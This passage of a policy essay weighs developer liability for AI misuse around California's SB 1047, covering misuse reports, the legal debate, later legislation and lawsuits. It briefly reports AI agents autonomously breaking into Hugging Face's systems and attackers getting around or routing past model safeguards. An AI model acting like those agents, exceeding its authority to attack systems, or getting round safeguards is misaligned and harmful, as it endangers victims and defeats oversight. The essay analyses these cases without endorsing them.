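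Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, criminals stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider. One breach of a software company exposed data from roughly 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers".

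The same document describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. SB 1047 did not name conventional rockets, though its clause on comparably grave harms might have covered them if enough people had died.

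#### Biology

Since Calvin's interview, the companies' own assessments have changed most on biological risk. According to the 2026 safety report, several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. One recent model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The report says it is still unclear how much this increases the real danger, since an attacker also needs materials and practical skill.

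Anthropic went further in September 2026, when it wrote that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. It therefore released its most capable models with stronger restrictions. A company that has written this would find it hard to tell a court that it had not foreseen such misuse.

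Anthropic's records also include five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm or that the cases showed an imminent threat. In a case involving bird flu, its safeguards had limited the researcher to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. This suggests that safeguards can work. But in another case, a platform used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, so one developer's precautions did not necessarily stop the work.

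The filter barely interfered with two other researchers' work on toxins, because Anthropic had designed it mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concluded that no filter can reliably tell a medical researcher from a weapons researcher, and that developers can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. This kind of care is likely to cost a developer more in lost customers than in testing, and Calvin's estimate left out the lost customers.

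#### Terrorism and what is still missing

Outsiders can test for misuse too. In July 2026, Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* described a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, which put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models. About a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help, and open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request. A developer could run a similar test before release. But the benchmark measures answers to single prompts, and an attacker would need much more than a useful answer to succeed.

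*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats the first major attack as still to come, but notes that developers and government institutes now consider one a credible concern. None of the cases described here involved mass deaths. The supporters' claim that people would misuse models in known ways has therefore held up well, but their claim about catastrophes is still a forecast. Developers now take that forecast more seriously than Calvin's remarks about GPT-4 would have suggested.

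The companies' reports probably miss a lot of misuse, because a company can investigate only what happens on its own systems. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, its developer can't see how it is used. One Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's records was using a privately hosted model alongside Claude, and Anthropic could describe only the researcher's use of Claude in detail.

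#### Agents acting on their own

The best-known AI incident of 2026 happened that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, treats the breach as a case of agents pursuing a misaligned goal. Nobody had asked a model to attack Hugging Face, so the breach does not belong in the record of misuse and offers little evidence about whether developers can foresee crimes by their users. SB 1047 covered autonomous conduct of this kind in a separate clause. A developer's responsibility for such conduct is easier to argue because there is no criminal to blame instead.

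## Should a developer answer for someone else's crime?

Foreseeable misuse is not necessarily the developer's responsibility. Several opponents of SB 1047 thought that responsibility belonged with whoever misused a model or built a dangerous product from it. The law professor Gabriel Weil, by contrast, thought the bill was too lenient on developers.

### Motors, blenders and bombs

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that lawmakers should regulate applications, not technologies. An electric motor, for example, is a technology whose applications include blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs. If the law made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, Ng wrote, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. He thought it was practically impossible for an AI developer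 to ensure that nobody would use its model to do $500 million of damage.

Nathan Calvin answered a similar comparison, with car engines, in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He said a manufacturer would be liable if it chose an engine design that would explode when a driver misused the car, even though it had a reasonable alternative.

Calvin was right that misuse does not automatically excuse the maker of a general-purpose part. But an engine that explodes has failed, while the motor in Ng's bomb works perfectly, as does a model that writes good code for an attacker. Calvin's reply also depends on there being a safer design, which Ng doubted. He pointed out that there was no known defence against someone fine-tuning an open model to remove its safety training, and that users could get around closed models' safeguards too.

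Ng's own proposal leaves a gap when someone misuses a chatbot directly. Regulators can inspect a medical device that a company builds on a model, but someone who asks a chatbot for help attacking a power grid has no product to inspect and is already breaking the law. Whoever runs the chatbot, often the model's developer, is best placed to take precautions. Ng's distinction works better when the developer supplies only the model and another company builds the product.

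### Predicting every use

Fei-Fei Li objected instead that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every possible use of their models. Writing in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), she expected the bill to make them "pull back and act defensively". A group of organisations and individuals went further in the *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They claimed that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused" before training began.

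The coalition was criticizing an early version of the bill, which still contained the exemption that the Assembly committee removed in June. Even that version only required developers claiming the exemption to "reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities, which is less than a guarantee. The bill would not have applied to Li's budding coders, who spend far less than its thresholds.

Senator Wiener described the duty more modestly in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had criticised the bill. He wrote that developers had to test their largest models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps if they found it. A developer can notice that its model is good at designing pathogens without predicting everything else that people will do with it.

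This answers Li's point about prediction, but not her point about defensive behaviour. A court decides what reasonable care required only after something has gone wrong, when everyone knows which misuse occurred and can easily overestimate how obvious it was. A developer who expects this has a reason to be more cautious than the law requires. The extra caution might be good if it means another month of testing, but it could do harm if it means refusing medical researchers a useful model.

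### Models that a developer cannot take back

Several members of Congress wrote to Wiener that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, because it would make the original developer liable for other people's misuse. Lawrence Lessig (2024) called their claim wrong in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, published in *The Nation* the day after the bill passed. He wrote that the bill "creates no liability simply because" someone misuses a model. The developer would be liable only if it had also failed to take reasonable care.

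Lessig asked which other industry may release a product that poses unreasonable risks of catastrophe without facing regulation or liability. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but he pointed out that they don't bind tort law. Calvin explained that a licence is an agreement between the developer and the user, and a stranger whom the user injures never agreed to it.

The members of Congress, like Li, also objected to a "kill switch" that would let developers turn off models other people had built on. Lessig and Wiener replied that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer still controlled, which is what the bill said. Lessig added that the ability to shut a model down, like circuit breakers in an electrical grid, would make it more attractive to build on. But this advantage would not extend to downloaded copies, which the developer cannot shut down.

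Lessig described the legal test correctly, but the members of Congress could still have been right about its effect. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve its safeguards after release, while one that publishes a model's parameters has to get everything right beforehand. If its tests find a catastrophic capability and anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards, reasonable care may well mean not publishing. Lessig's claim that the bill did nothing to "restrict access" to models was therefore too strong.

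Calvin told 80,000 Hours that critics of the bill's approach to open models had some good-faith objections, and described their argument that open-weight developers might find it harder to comply. But he noted that the bill covered no existing model, and that the best open model below its cost threshold was improving considerably each year.

In Justice Traynor's bulldozer case, a simple lock would have prevented the accident. No comparable safeguard lasts on an open-weight model, so the developer's main precaution is to withhold the model, or at least its most dangerous abilities. Supporters could defend withholding a model that would make mass killing easy, but this is much harder to defend when the danger is uncertain and thousands of researchers and companies would have used the model well. Lessig's reply does not help a developer decide whether to withhold a model in that situation.

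### Weil's case for strict liability

In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024), who teaches at Touro Law, accepted that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development and thought the danger justified it. He complained that the bill relied too much on proving fault. He was writing in May about an early version, but most of his argument applies to the final one too.

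Weil started from the premise that nobody knows how to make the most advanced AI systems safe. A developer could follow every accepted practice and still release a dangerous model. If nobody had yet thought of a better safety plan, it would be extremely difficult to prove that the developer's plan was inadequate. Weil therefore wanted developers to pay for harm even when the state could not prove that a particular dangerous capability was foreseeable or that the safety plan fell short. A developer would then look for new ways to make its model safe, instead of asking which requirements it had to meet.

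In the earlier power grid example, a developer with thorough tests and good safeguards would probably have escaped liability under SB 1047, but under strict liability these precautions would not be a defence.

Weil based his proposal on the law of abnormally dangerous activities, which already makes companies that use explosives strictly liable. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, as he quotes it, requires that the activity create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. Foreseeability still matters, but a court would ask whether building such models is dangerous in general, not whether the developer should have foreseen this particular danger.

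Strict liability gives a company less reason to be careful when it cannot afford the damage. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model causes $100 billion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt. (These figures are only an illustration.)

- Expected harm to everyone: 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion.
- Expected cost to the developer: 1% × $5 billion = $50 million.

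A precaution that removed the whole risk would be worth up to $1 billion to society, but a developer considering only its own finances would pay no more than $50 million for it. Weil proposed two remedies. The first was to require developers of hazardous models to buy insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would have to approve of the risk. If the required cover were $20 billion, the insurer's expected payout would be $200 million, and it would set its premium accordingly. The second was to let courts award large punitive damages after a smaller accident that showed a catastrophe had been likely, while the company could still pay them. Weil also wanted to base the bill's civil penalties on the risk a model created instead of the cost of training it.

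Weil answered the objection that strict liability would discourage innovation by arguing that models which do more good than harm should still be profitable after their developers pay for the harm. That assumes the developer collects enough of the benefit. A company that gives away an open-weight model may collect very little of it but would still owe the full cost of any harm. Ng's motor example is a serious objection to Weil's proposal, even though it described SB 1047 poorly.

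The proposal also fits some kinds of misuse better than others. Weil was mainly concerned with harms that arise from building systems with "unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behavior". An example is a model that unexpectedly turns out to be able to design a virus. The proposal fits less clearly when a criminal exploits an ability the developer knew about and had carefully guarded. Weil's article does not discuss how far the criminal's choice should reduce what the developer owes.

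Calvin told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI safety wanted stronger measures than the bill contained, such as strict liability. The bill's standard was therefore a compromise within the movement as well as with industry.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention liability for misuse. Newsom objected mainly to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for not being based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

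He did agree with supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also called for "severe consequences for bad actors", without saying whether he meant criminals, careless companies or both. Nothing in the message suggests that he rejected the principle of developer responsibility, though he didn't endorse it there either.

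His objection to the threshold had some merit. The R Street coalition had pointed out that computing costs fall quickly, so a competitor might train a similar model six months later for less than $100 million and escape regulation. Calvin had conceded that the bill would miss some dangerous models. He compared the threshold to a speed limit, which is somewhat arbitrary but gives people a clear rule. He also doubted that California's liability law could do much to stop the spread of a dangerous model that anyone could train for $10,000.

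Newsom's point about high-risk settings is close to Ng's argument for regulating applications and shares its weakness on misuse. A hospital or a bank can tell a regulator how it uses AI, but an attacker picks the setting in secret, perhaps using a general-purpose model that the developer intended for office work.

### What California passed instead

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener had also written. It requires large AI companies to publish and follow a plan for managing risk, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Kraus, 2026, *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*). It left out SB 1047's liability provisions. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

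This matters a lot if a company writes a poor plan and follows it faithfully. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that the plan itself fell short of reasonable care. SB 53 makes the company's choices public, but victims of a catastrophe would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law, where duty and superseding cause are difficult issues.

Wiener has since said that the narrower law was a mistake. He was responding to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. State officials said the breach was below SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

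California also passed AB 316 in 2025, which applies to civil lawsuits over harm from AI. The passage Kraus quotes bars defendants from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". A company whose agent breaks into a hospital's computers therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. Kraus points out that the law removes this defence but does not create liability, so the hospital would still have to prove its case. The passage also does not stop a developer from blaming a human criminal, which is the most important defence in misuse cases.

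### The White House proposal

On 20 March 2026 the Trump administration released *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a list of recommendations to Congress. One of them, which Kraus quotes, is that states should not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, by the law firm Proskauer, calls this "something like a liability shield" and compares it with Section 230, the federal law that does not treat websites as the publisher of what their users post. Calvin had complained in 2024 that AI companies behaved as if they already had such an exemption.

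It is unclear how far the shield would reach, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted. The framework would let states enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers. That might allow a victim's negligence lawsuit, since negligence law applies to everyone, but block a statute written for AI developers, like SB 1047.

The word "for" in the proposed ban is also a problem. Supporters of SB 1047 would say that their bill penalised a developer for its own carelessness, not for the criminal's conduct. If a court accepted that, the ban might not have stopped SB 1047, although the administration presumably meant it to stop such laws.

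The framework does not change any state's law unless Congress acts on it, and Kraus thought Congress was unlikely to pass it as written. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### The push for liability in Congress

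By September some senators were discussing a federal duty much like the one in SB 1047. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported talks on making companies responsible for designing safe products. The proposal would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). But the draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), so supporters of developer responsibility might gain a national duty of care but lose the freedom to pass stronger state laws. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action that year, but found negotiators divided over how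 far to go.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued more directly for liability. At a hearing on 30 September, he said that if a company makes an AI product "in a reckless kind of way" and it shuts down a hospital or a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) described his plan to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that by the next day he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents.

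Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A developer that never ran an obvious test might be negligent without being reckless. In that respect, Hawley's plan is less demanding of developers than SB 1047 was. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged the senators to adopt a tougher standard, strict liability. He also thought existing state tort law could already hold AI companies accountable.

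Hawley disagreed with the White House and much of his party. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Supporters of SB 1047 had wanted to turn this kind of voluntary promise into law.

Other proposals would help victims sue:

- The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would let people bring product liability claims in federal court when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.
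- A Senate draft that the law firm Barnes & Thornburg analysed in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* would treat a business that deploys an AI product and intentionally misuses it as if it were the developer. If both contributed to the harm, they would be jointly and severally liable, which normally lets a victim collect the full amount from either.
- Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which she released in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.

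Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They were preparing bills on AI testing, consumer protection and company liability for when they take control in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### The first lawsuits

Meanwhile, victims of ordinary crimes have been suing under existing law. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that the company faced more than 50 such suits by early September 2026. Thirty new ones concerned a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people.

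OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's account in June 2025, after she repeatedly described gun violence to ChatGPT. Employees discussed whether to call the police, and the company decided against it. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding the attacker. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has asked federal judge Jacqueline Corley to dismiss the cases and denies having a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens a specific person.

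A widow is also suing OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked the First Amendment. She replies that free speech does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Another lawsuit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband.

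SB 1047 was concerned with whether a developer is careless to release a model without adequate safeguards. A ruling that OpenAI should have warned the police would not decide that question. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can point to what OpenAI knew about one user, but the developer of an open-weight model usually has no such knowledge, so a duty to warn would rarely apply. Victims would have to argue that publishing the model was itself careless.
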